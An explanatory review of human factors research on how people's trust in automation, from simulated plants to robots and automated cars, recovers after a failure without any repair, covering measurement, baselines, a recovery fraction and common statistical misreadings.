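# How trust in automation recovers, or fails to recover, after a failure when nothing is done to repair it

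## Basic terms for trust, reliance and failure

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns how people come to depend on systems that do part of their work, and how experience changes that dependence. Researchers have studied it among pilots, ships' crews and industrial operators, and more recently among people who use robots, automated cars and AI advisers. Much of this research examines what happens when a system makes an error and its user trusts it less but keeps using it. When nobody apologises, explains the error or retrains the user, only further use can restore trust, which may recover quickly, slowly, partly or not at all.

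A driver's automated car fails to detect a mattress in her lane on a motorway. The car keeps its speed and gives no warning, and she brakes just in time. No message about the incident ever appears. For the next month the car drives without a fault. What will she think of the car by then, and what should she think?

Experiments can answer the first question. The second depends on how much she has learned during the month, which may be very little. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue for measuring drivers' experience by the number of distinct situations they have met rather than by hours or kilometres. If she has driven the same clear commute every day, she has learned a good deal about how the car keeps its lane on that road, but almost nothing about how it handles objects in its path.

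### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely adopted definition of trust: the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a driver trusts her car if she expects it to get her home safely through unpredictable traffic. Where there is no uncertainty, or nothing to lose, certainty and control take the place of trust, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021).

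Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that the car detects most obstacles, feels that this is good enough, plans to switch the system on at the next junction, and does so. Any step can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

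Reliance means leaving a task to the system, or taking no action because the system reports nothing wrong, as when a driver glances at her phone because no warning has sounded. Compliance means acting on an alarm or a recommendation, as when she brakes after a warning. Missed hazards damage reliance because the driver learns that she may be in danger even when no warning sounds. If warnings sound when there is no danger, the false alarms damage compliance, and in experiments they often weaken reliance too.

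Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for good and bad patterns of use. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off, as when the driver engages the system for a motorway trip. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is leaving automation idle when it would have improved the result. Lee and See also describe how some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

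False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but raises a false alarm in 1% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe checks. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. It stays silent in nearly 99,000 checks and misses a hazard in only one of them. A user therefore has excellent grounds for relying on the detector's silence but rather poor grounds for complying with its alarms.

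Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A driver who correctly expects her car to cope with motorways but not with snow has well-calibrated trust. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. After the mattress incident, a driver whose trust has high functional specificity doubts the car's obstacle detection but still lets it steer, while a driver whose trust has low specificity doubts the whole car.

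Calibration compares a user's trust with how trustworthy the machine actually is, which the user usually cannot see. If the manufacturer fixed the fault overnight without telling anyone, the driver's continuing doubt would be badly calibrated, even though it may be exactly what her evidence supports. This report uses "warranted trust" to mean the level of trust that the available evidence justifies, which can differ from the calibrated level.

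### Malfunctions, announced limits and long spells of poor reliability

Researchers generally understand automation failure as performance that falls short of a widely accepted standard or expectation, according to Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. This definition does not specify whose expectation counts or where the system ends. A system can fail even when every part works to exacting standards. In Chiou's example, a combination of hospital monitoring devices can lead to medical errors and to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less because there are so many alarms. The user's own expectation presumably matters most for their trust, and three kinds of bad event violate it in different ways.

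A malfunction is a failure to do what the designers intended, as with the unseen mattress. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) staged a small malfunction in the laboratory, in which a robot arm did not fully close its gripper on a puzzle piece but still went through the motions of placing it. Repeats of the same fault lowered trust less than a series of different faults did, perhaps because people could anticipate a familiar fault.

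An announced limit differs from a failure because the system is working as designed. At Level 3 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), the car drives and the person may stop watching the road. When the car approaches roadworks or an exit that it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. Walker and colleagues count a driver who gets ready before an expected request as an example of good calibration. Such a driver may trust the car less near roadworks without trusting it less elsewhere. She has also learned that the car can detect at least some of its limits, whereas the driver who met the mattress has learned that it can miss them.

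The timing of the announcement matters. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues of 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Participants read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers' understanding of the system came to exclude limits they had read about but never met on the road. A limit that appears only in the manual may therefore feel like a malfunction when it finally occurs.

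The third kind of event is a long period of poor reliability. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, reports an experiment in which an aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even after the aid became perfect. One explanation in the post is that people learned early that their own judgement was better and stopped considering the aid's recommendations.

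Even a user who only counted the aid's errors would treat a spell like this differently from a single malfunction. After one error in 200 trials, the aid has been right 99.5% of the time. If it is right half the time for 100 trials and always right for the next 100, it has been right 75% of the time, even though it no longer makes errors. Experiments on recovery have used all three kinds of event, and their results differ depending on the kind.

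### Unaided recovery and deliberate repair

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) defines trust repair as an act by an autonomous system that aims to raise a person's trust again after something has lowered it. The system may apologise, explain the error or deny it. Unaided recovery is a rise in trust that comes from further use alone, without an apology, explanation, promise or retraining. How large a rise must be to count as recovery depends on the baseline, which is the earlier or comparison level of trust used to judge it.

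The two routes give the user different information. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust in a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation gives the user direct information about process. The driver in the opening case sees only performance, one good trip after another, and must infer process and purpose. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these grounds can be quite volatile, while trust based on several tends to be more robust.

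Unaided recovery matters in practice because many systems cannot attempt a repair. A machine has to detect an error before it can apologise for it, and Tabatabaei and colleagues observe that robots can detect some of their failures only partly, or not at all. In their experiment, 54 people each solved six puzzles with the robot arm, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth. After a failure the robot either carried on without mentioning it, admitted that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised, in most cases also correcting it. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure in either way. The silent version is the closest to the car and the mattress. But the robot failed in every second puzzle, which left little time for trust to recover, so the experiment is better evidence that silence lowers ratings than of what follows a single silent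 error.

Ku's (2024) thesis, *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, also starts from the point that most technology cannot initiate repair. Ku measured people's trust before, during and after a set of automation failures in a computer task. People with higher fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems, recovered more trust, but working memory did not predict recovery. This may be because people who get no explanation have to work out for themselves what the renewed good performance means, and some do this more readily than others.

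A second reason to study the unaided case is that repair experiments need it as a baseline. If trust stands at 80 on a 100-point scale, falls to 50 after an error, and reaches 65 some time after an apology, the apology appears to have restored 15 points. But if a group that received no apology climbs from 50 to 62 over the same period, the apology added only three. Pak and Rovira found that most repair studies compare strategies by measuring trust only after the repair, and that not all measure it both before and after the failure. Researchers can use such designs to rank apologies against explanations, but without an untreated group they cannot tell how much trust would have returned anyway.

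The timing of measurement also matters. Pak and Rovira discuss an online simulation of an emergency evacuation, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in which a robot's apologies and promises worked when they came late but not when they came straight after the error. Pak and Rovira suggest that the early ones did work, but that their effect had faded by the end of the study, when the researchers measured trust. If so, whether an apology appears to work can depend on when researchers measure trust, and they need to measure it in an untreated group at the same times as in the other groups.

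### How researchers measure trust and use

Kohn and colleagues counted thirty ways of measuring trust in automation, sixteen of them forms of self-report. The most frequently used published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, with items on reliability, integrity and suspicions, such as whether the system is deceptive. Because of its length, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the experiment. They can use it to compare trust before and after a failure, but not to track how trust changes in between.

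Many researchers measure trust with a single question, asking how much a person trusts the system and repeating the question throughout the task. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they made a first choice alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and then rated their trust on a sliding scale. Ratings this frequent show trust falling and recovering from trial to trial. In this study, trust fell further after the aid made an error if the final outcome was also bad. However, frequent ratings interrupt the task, which makes them impractical for someone driving in traffic, for example. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* considers self-report too intrusive for applied settings.

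Measures of use record behaviour instead. In a simulated plant or a car, the usual one is the share of time that the person leaves the system in automatic mode. With alarms, researchers count how often people respond and how fast. With advice, they record how often people follow it or, for numerical estimates, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

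Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it entirely.

Behaviour is also an incomplete measure of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may make the same decision to rely on a system while one thinks it trustworthy and the other does not. And while someone is not using a system, their behaviour cannot show whether their trust has changed, though they could still answer a question about it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews studies in which ratings and behaviour sometimes agree closely and sometimes differ considerably, so a recovery in one does not prove a recovery in the other.

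## What it means for trust to recover

Whichever measure researchers use, the same results can show a full recovery against one baseline, or comparison level, and a weak recovery against another.

### Four baselines

The pre-use level is a person's trust in a system before she has used it. It reflects advertising, hearsay and her general attitude to machines. If her trust falls after a failure and later returns only to this level, she trusts the system about as much as she did when she knew it only by reputation.

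The pre-failure level is her trust just before the failure, after she has seen the system work. It is usually higher than the pre-use level, because trust tends to grow while a system performs well. When people say trust has recovered, they probably mean that it has returned to this level.

A no-failure group is a set of comparable people who use the same system for the same time without seeing it fail. Their trust may keep growing, so someone whose trust has returned to its pre-failure level may still trust the system less than she would have without the failure. This group is the only baseline that separates the effect of the failure from the effect of using the system for longer.

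Warranted trust, the level that the user's evidence justifies, may be lower than any of these. If a failure exposed a real weakness, the old level of trust was too high, and a driver who returns to it is overconfident again. Walker and colleagues criticise researchers who aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology. But warranted trust is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the system fails and what users have been able to observe, and a rating of 5 on a 7-point scale does not correspond to any particular failure rate.

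### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction, R, is the share of the lost trust that a person or group has regained:

R = (later trust − trust just after the failure) / (trust just before the failure − trust just after the failure)

R is 0 if trust stays where the failure left it, 1 if it returns to the pre-failure level, and more than 1 if it rises above that level.

Suppose a group rates its trust in a system on a 7-point scale. The average is 4.5 before use, 5.5 just before a failure, 4.0 just after it and 5.0 at the end of the study. Recovery is complete relative to the pre-use level, since trust ends 0.5 points above it. Relative to the pre-failure level, the group has regained 1.0 of the 1.5 points it lost, so R is 67%. Over the same period, trust in a no-failure group rises from 5.5 to 5.9. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1.5 points just after the failure to 0.9 at the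 end, so 40% of it has closed. All three results are correct, but a researcher who reported only one could make the recovery look complete or rather poor.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam blocks and, in a separate task, counted bricks. In each task the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face and apologised. The students' trust averaged 65.3 out of 100 before they used the robot. In the delivery task it rose to 76.5, fell to 57.0 after the failure and came back to 65.6 after the apology. Trust therefore returned to its level before use but regained less than half of what it had lost after the failure. This recovery was not unaided, since the robot apologised and did no further work before the last rating.

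In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and the others that it had to help someone leave the building. It then went back to helping everyone. The players who got no further explanation come fairly close to the case where nothing is done to repair trust, although a refusal is not a malfunction.

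| Group | Just before | Just after | Later | R | Later ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, delivery | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% | 86% |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% | 83% |
| Webb and colleagues, no explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% | 77% |
| Webb and colleagues, explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% | 99% |

The last column gives later trust as a percentage of pre-failure trust, a different measure that is also called recovery. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) uses it for a simulation of trust between parties that both cooperate and compete, in which trust typically reached about 111% of its old level after 35 periods of cooperation. The two measures can rank groups differently. The players who got no explanation have the lowest percentage in the last column, but they regained a larger share of their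 lost trust than the students did in either task. Their percentage is low because they lost so much trust at first, and it was already 53% just after the refusal. Unlike R, the percentage also depends on whether a scale starts at 0 or 1.

R is unstable when the loss is small. Someone whose trust drops by 0.1 points and later rises by 0.3 has an R of 300%, so it is safer to calculate R from group averages than to average individual values of R. Trust just after the failure also appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If a passing annoyance lowers that rating from 4.0 to 3.8 in the example above, R rises from 67% to 71% although nothing about the recovery has changed.

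The same kind of overlap can make it look as if the people who lose the most trust also regain the most. Stroke researchers have argued over a similar pattern, in which the patients with the worst initial impairment seem to improve the most. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) points out that even if first and second scores are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the first scores will have a correlation of about −0.71 with the change between them. In reply, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* describes methods that avoid this artefact and finds that the pattern is real in several sets of stroke data. A claim that larger losses of trust lead to larger gains would need similar checks.

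### The shape of recovery

Trust lost in one step usually takes several to recover. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an image-recognition experiment in which a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points out of 100 and a correct one raised it by 1.2 when the person's own first and final answers were both right. When both answers were wrong, the drop was 4.2 points and the gain was 1.6. On average, it took about three correct recommendations to make up for one error.

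Trust often recovers fastest at the start. In a driving simulator experiment reported in *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), nearly three quarters of the rise in trust after a malfunction had appeared by the next rating. Trust then tends to level off, and it may settle below its level before the failure.

Trust follows this curve if each good trial closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Suppose trust has fallen from 5.5 to 4.0, the new ceiling is 5.0, and each good trial closes half of the distance. Trust then rises to 4.5, 4.75, 4.88 and 4.94 over four good trials. Most of the gain comes in the first two, and R never passes 67%, however long the system keeps working.

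Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, use a model that suggests one reason for the slowdown. It treats trust as the share of a person's total evidence that is favourable:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α is the weight of good experience and β is the weight of bad experience, and both include the person's prior beliefs. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, possibly larger, amount to β. As α + β grows, any single event matters less.

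The model also implies that a failure takes more successes to undo when trust was high. If successes and failures carry equal weight, canceling one failure takes α/β successes. That is one success for someone whose trust was at 0.5, and nine for someone whose trust was at 0.9, who had nine times as much good evidence as bad. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, the numbers become three and 27.

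But in this model, trust keeps rising toward complete trust as long as the system never fails again. It rises more and more slowly, but it eventually passes its old level. If trust instead levels off below its old level for good, there must be another explanation. For example, a driver may have concluded that her car has a permanent blind spot, and further trips on clear roads give her no reason to change her mind.

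### Ways to misread a recovery

The most common mistake is probably to treat a non-significant difference as proof that there is no difference. A non-significant result means chance could fairly easily have produced a gap of the observed size. In a small study, this can happen even when the real gap is large. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding misread it this way.

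Research on trust recovery is especially prone to mistaking a nonsignificant difference for no difference, because a full recovery is the absence of a difference. Kraus et al. compared drivers who had experienced a malfunction with drivers who had not, 31 people in all. They found no significant difference in trust at the end of the drive and concluded that the malfunction had no long-term effect. The malfunction group's average was slightly higher. But the averages and spreads they report give a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, from about 0.45 points lower in the malfunction group to about one point higher. The malfunction had initially lowered trust by 0.63 points, so the results are compatible with more than half of that loss remaining.

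A related mistake is to infer that two groups differ because a change is significant in one and not in the other. Webb and colleagues gave their players a trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points among players who got no explanation and by 5.79 among those who got one. The first fall was just significant and the second was not. Webb and colleagues took this as a further sign that the explanation helped, but the falls differ by only about half a point. The ratings made during the game are much better evidence, because they clearly differed between the groups at the end.

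Equivalence testing is the proper way to show that trust has returned. Researchers first decide how small a difference in trust must be to not matter in practice. They then test whether they can rule out a larger difference in either direction, by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen limits. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a practical guide for psychologists, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the logic.

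Suppose researchers decide that a difference of 0.3 points on a 7-point scale is too small to matter. If later trust averages 0.1 points below the pre-failure level, with an interval from 0.25 below to 0.05 above, they can call the two levels equivalent. If the average is the same but the interval runs from 0.6 below to 0.4 above, the result is inconclusive. Neither difference is significantly different from zero. Researchers have to use judgement to set the limits, and Tomek and colleagues ask them to state and defend their choice. For trust, a sensible limit might be the smallest change that affects whether people use the system.

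Averages can also hide people whose trust never returns. If the average at the end of the invented study is 5.0, everyone may have stopped at 5.0, or eight people out of ten may have returned to 5.5 while two stayed at 3.0. In the second case, most users need no help, but a minority may be about to give up on the system.

Real groups divide in this way. Chung and Yang had 130 people work through 100 trials with an automated threat detector and rate their trust after each one. They classed 91 people as steady updaters, whose trust followed the model above, 14 as oscillators, whose trust swung widely, and 25 as disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low. The disbelievers checked the detector's advice for themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the steady updaters, and had lower total scores. The detector was wrong in at least 30% of trials, so their low trust was not a failure to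 recover from a single error. Still, an average over all 130 people would have hidden it. *Bimodal Trust*, by Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues, similarly distinguishes drivers with high trust from drivers with low trust. Among the students who worked with the four-legged robot, the five with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it even less after its first apology, while the group's average trust rose.

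Another problem is that people who already rate their trust at 6.8 out of 7 can barely raise their rating, even if their trust is still growing. If a no-failure group reaches this point, people who saw a failure can appear to catch up only because the no-failure group's ratings can't rise much further. Hope and colleagues demonstrate a similar distortion with simulated stroke patients. They gave every patient the same 33-point improvement on a 66-point scale but capped the scores at 66. The patients with the worst starting scores then appeared to have improved the most, because the others had hit the cap.

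People who quit can distort the result even more. Suppose that just after a failure, eight people rate their trust at 4.5 and two at 2.0, an average of 4.0. The two then stop using the system and drop out of the study. The remaining eight average 4.5, which looks like a recovery of a third of the original 1.5-point loss, although nobody's trust has changed. Many experiments avoid this by giving participants no way to quit. The players in the firefighting game, for instance, could not put out some of the fires without the robot. But such experiments may overstate recovery in ordinary life, where people who have lost trust can stop using the system and never see it improve.

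Finally, a study may end too soon to show whether trust will recover fully. Suppose trust has fallen from 5.5 to 4.0 in two groups. In one group, it recovers toward a ceiling of 5.0 and covers half of the remaining distance on each trial. In the other, it recovers toward the original 5.5 but covers only 30% of the remaining distance on each trial. After two trials, trust is at 4.75 in the first group and 4.77 in the second, a difference no realistic study could detect. After ten trials, it is at 5.0 and about 5.5. Most studies of trust in automated vehicles use simulators and last about two hours per participant, according to Walker and colleagues, who call for longer studies in real settings.

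### What a good study needs

A study of unaided recovery needs a trust rating just before the failure and another right after it. If the second rating comes several trials late, trust has already partly recovered and the loss looks smaller than it was. A rating before first use is also useful because it shows how much of the pre-failure trust came from experience.

A no-failure group is needed to show how trust would have changed without the failure. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random. Small groups can still differ by chance at the start, so researchers should compare how much trust changed in each group as well as its final level. Mishler and Jing (2020) used such a design in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving*, measuring trust after a practice session and after each of seven drives. The automation failed in the fourth drive for one group but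 handled it perfectly for another.

The study also needs enough later trials for the curve to level off. Researchers may not know in advance how fast trust will return, so the safest course is to continue until several ratings in a row show little change. Frequent ratings call for a short questionnaire, but Walker and colleagues advise against relying on a single question if a validated scale is practical. Kraus et al. compromised by using seven questions at the most important moments and five at the others. Researchers should also publish the spread of individual curves and report how many people quit and what their last ratings were.

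A good study measures use as well as trust. To measure use, researchers have to give people a real choice, such as switching the system off, doing the task themselves or taking time to check its advice. Chung and Yang's participants could check the detector's advice, but they had to leave a tracking task to do it and could lose points. If researchers record such choices before and after the failure, they can calculate a recovery fraction for use, as they do for trust, and see whether the two agree.

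## Gradual recovery among operators of simulated plants and robots

Some of the earliest measurements of how trust falls and returns come from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, participants controlled the plant's two pumps and heater, leaving each on automatic or working it by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

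Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted the results for fighter cockpits in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report that the faults made the plant depart from the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The error varied randomly around its average, so an operator could not cancel it exactly by raising or lowering the setting.

Trust rose gradually while the pump worked, dropped steeply after each fault, and did not recover immediately. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on four experiments with the plant, found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. An operator could therefore finish a trial without faults and still trust the pump less than before the earlier fault. Researchers call this inertia, meaning that trust changes more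 slowly than the performance it responds to.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation in which present trust depends on previous trust, on the plant's performance and on any fault. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its general form, and Raeth and Reising give the coefficients:

Trust(t) = 0.570 × Trust(t−1) + 0.062 × Performance(t) − 0.013 × Performance(t−1) − 0.740 × Fault(t) + 0.296 × Fault(t−1)

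Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance from 0 to 100% of the best possible result. Fault is 0 in a trial without a fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the four sizes of fault. The general form also has a term for random variation.

The coefficient of 0.570 on previous trust is the carry-over. Suppose that carry-over alone determines recovery and equals 0.6, and that a fault lowers trust from a settled level of 8 to 5. The three-point gap shrinks to 1.8 after one clean trial, 1.08 after two and 0.65 after three, when about 22% of it is left (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). After ten clean trials, less than 1% is left. With a carry-over of 0.9, 73% of the gap would remain after three trials and 35% after ten.

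The full equation implies a faster recovery than this because of its last term. A fault of the largest size lowers trust by 2.96 points in the trial where it occurs. Carry-over alone would leave 1.69 points of that loss in the next trial, but the last term restores 1.18, so only 0.50 remains. If the fault also lowers performance by 20 percentage points for that one trial, trust falls by 4.20 points in total, and 0.95 of that loss remains after one trial without a fault.

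| Points of trust still missing | During the fault | After 1 clean trial | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over of 0.6 alone | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Full equation, performance unaffected | 2.96 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Full equation, performance 20 points lower during the fault | 4.20 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With Lee and Moray's coefficients, more than nine-tenths of the trust lost after a single fault returns after three fault-free trials. Trust takes longer to return if the plant needs several trials to get back to full output, because performance is a separate term in the equation.

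Because performance has this separate effect, trust can also rise while a fault continues. If performance stays the same, a permanent fault of the smallest size eventually lowers trust by about one point. But operators may learn to work around a faulty pump, and a performance improvement of nine percentage points would offset that loss. Offsetting the loss from the largest fault would take an improvement of about 36 percentage points.

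The equation can't show whether a failure permanently damages trust, because in the equation trust always moves back toward its old level once the faults stop and performance returns. Lee and Moray had a good reason for leaving out older events, because Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Still, the pump failed on only two occasions, so they had little opportunity to detect a small lasting loss.

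Later studies have supported part of this approach. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) compares models with one and two carry-over terms for people supervising an autonomous system, and concludes that one is a reasonable approximation over the period of interest. But *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) reports that a Bayesian model, which adds up a person's good and bad experiences, predicts trust better than an equation of Lee and Moray's type. One likely reason is that people's trust becomes more stable as they gain experience, but in the equation the hundredth trial affects trust as strongly as the first. With the coefficients above, the equation also predicts that a plant that always performed at 100% would end up with a trust rating of 11.4 out of 10.

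### Trust against self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when they trust it more than they are confident in their own manual control, and otherwise do the job themselves. An operator who trusts a pump moderately may still prefer to control it by hand if she is very good at doing so.

Suppose an operator's trust is 7 and her self-confidence is 6, so she leaves the pump on automatic. A fault lowers her trust to 4 and she takes over. Some trials later her trust has risen to 5.9, which is 63% of the way back, but under the rule she still works by hand because her trust is below her self-confidence. If her self-confidence has meanwhile risen to 7.5 because manual control went well, she won't return to automatic even if her trust recovers fully.

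The evidence for the rule is fairly strong. In Lee's 1992 thesis, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the automation. Because of this bias, two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could choose differently. The biases matched what the operators thought of automation in general.

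A fault can also lower operators' self-confidence, which makes it harder to predict how the fault will affect their use of the automation. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for Europe's air traffic management organisation, that whether self-confidence falls depends on how easily operators can tell their own effect on the plant from the automation's. If they can't, they may blame themselves for the pump's errors, and their trust and self-confidence fall together.

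Operators are also slow to switch control modes. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances hit the plant's manual controls. The others kept working by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. A lack of options can't explain why operators stayed with faulty manual controls, because automatic control still worked.

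Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, suggested why people might also return to automation slowly. If a pilot can do the task himself, the automation mainly saves him effort. Its failure then matters more to him than its recovery, so he switches it off quickly and back on slowly. Raeth and Reising think Riley's experiments support this. This behavior may be one source of hysteresis, in which people trust or use automation differently at the same level of reliability, depending on what came before. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, examines trust as reliability rises and falls.

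In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) extended this work by comparing automation with human partners. In two process-control experiments, participants could hand control of part of the plant to what they believed was either a machine or another operator. According to Kelly and colleagues, faults in the automation reduced trust, and fault-free running afterwards restored it. Self-confidence changed in a similar way. Trust predicted how much work people handed over in both conditions, though less strongly with human partners.

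Lewandowsky and his co-authors also defended the sudden drop in trust. An operator whose plant develops a fault may need to act at once, and waiting for more evidence could mean losing the batch or worse. There is no such urgency to regain trust. If the fault has cleared and the operator is in manual control, staying cautious for another few trials may require only some extra effort.

### A failed replication

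In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray also used a simulated pasteurisation plant. They found that any sign of incompetence in a pump reduced operators' trust, and that trust otherwise changed little with experience. Operators used the automation they trusted, but rejected automation they distrusted and watched it more closely.

They also asked how far distrust spreads. Kelly and colleagues relate that when a pump's display was faulty, operators also lost some trust in its control system, although the controls worked well. Their distrust did not spread to similar pumps that operated independently. Operators may therefore need to regain trust in a part of a faulty pump that never failed, while their trust in the rest of the plant survives.

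In 2021 Jieun Lee and colleagues published a replication. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists it as failed, and Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the work in detail. Twelve male students ran a newly programmed version of the plant. The most important disagreement with the earlier work was over the basis of trust. Muir had proposed that trust develops through faith (a conviction about what the machine will do in future), dependability (a judgement of its character) and predictability, but in the new data dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The students also used automatic control more than manual control, and scored well with it, whereas Muir and Moray's operators had done the opposite.

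The replication compared pumps with different properties, and it disagrees with the original mainly about the basis of trust and the preference for manual control. None of this contradicts the recovery of trust after a fault. The thesis also includes a driving experiment and a second plant experiment, and concludes from the series that people regain trust lost to a fault when the machine then runs without errors.

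The failed replication does weaken some predictions about use. If the operators of the 1990s had an unusually strong preference for manual control, they would have been slow to return to the automation after a fault, and people who start out preferring automatic control might return sooner. The thesis also reports that failures can have a relatively small effect on trust in process-control tasks, which is a reason to doubt that Lee and Moray's coefficients hold for people in general. But the replication had only 12 students, so its estimates are uncertain too.

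### Runs of faults and scattered faults

Itoh, Abe and Tanaka (1999), in *Trust in and use of automation*, compared isolated malfunctions with consecutive ones. Isolated malfunctions did not significantly reduce trust. Some operators stopped relying on the automation when the task was difficult for it, but their trust returned quickly under normal conditions, and they seemed to become less sensitive to isolated malfunctions as they met more of them. Consecutive malfunctions reduced trust significantly. Operators eventually stopped relying on the automation even for tasks it could do easily, and this effect lasted longer after longer runs of malfunctions.

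Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, kept the overall failure rate constant and varied only the spacing of the malfunctions. They measured how long operators took to decide and how often the operators intervened. Successive malfunctions again reduced trust, while spaced ones had little effect, so the total number of faults does not explain the difference.

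A carry-over model explains some of this. Suppose each fault lowers trust by one point, and 0.6 of any loss carries over to the next trial. Five faults in a row lower trust by 2.3 points, because each occurs before the effect of the last has faded. If five clean trials separate the faults, the loss never goes much above one point.

But the model predicts the duration of the effect poorly. In the model, trust takes five clean trials to come within 0.2 points of its old level after a run of either five or 20 faults, because the loss can never exceed 2.5 points. Itoh and colleagues found that longer runs had longer-lasting effects, so their operators cannot simply have been letting a bad impression fade at a fixed rate. The operators may have concluded that the machine had changed. A single fault in a long clean record looks like bad luck, but 20 in a row suggest that something has broken, and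 a few good trials don't tell the operator that anyone has fixed it.

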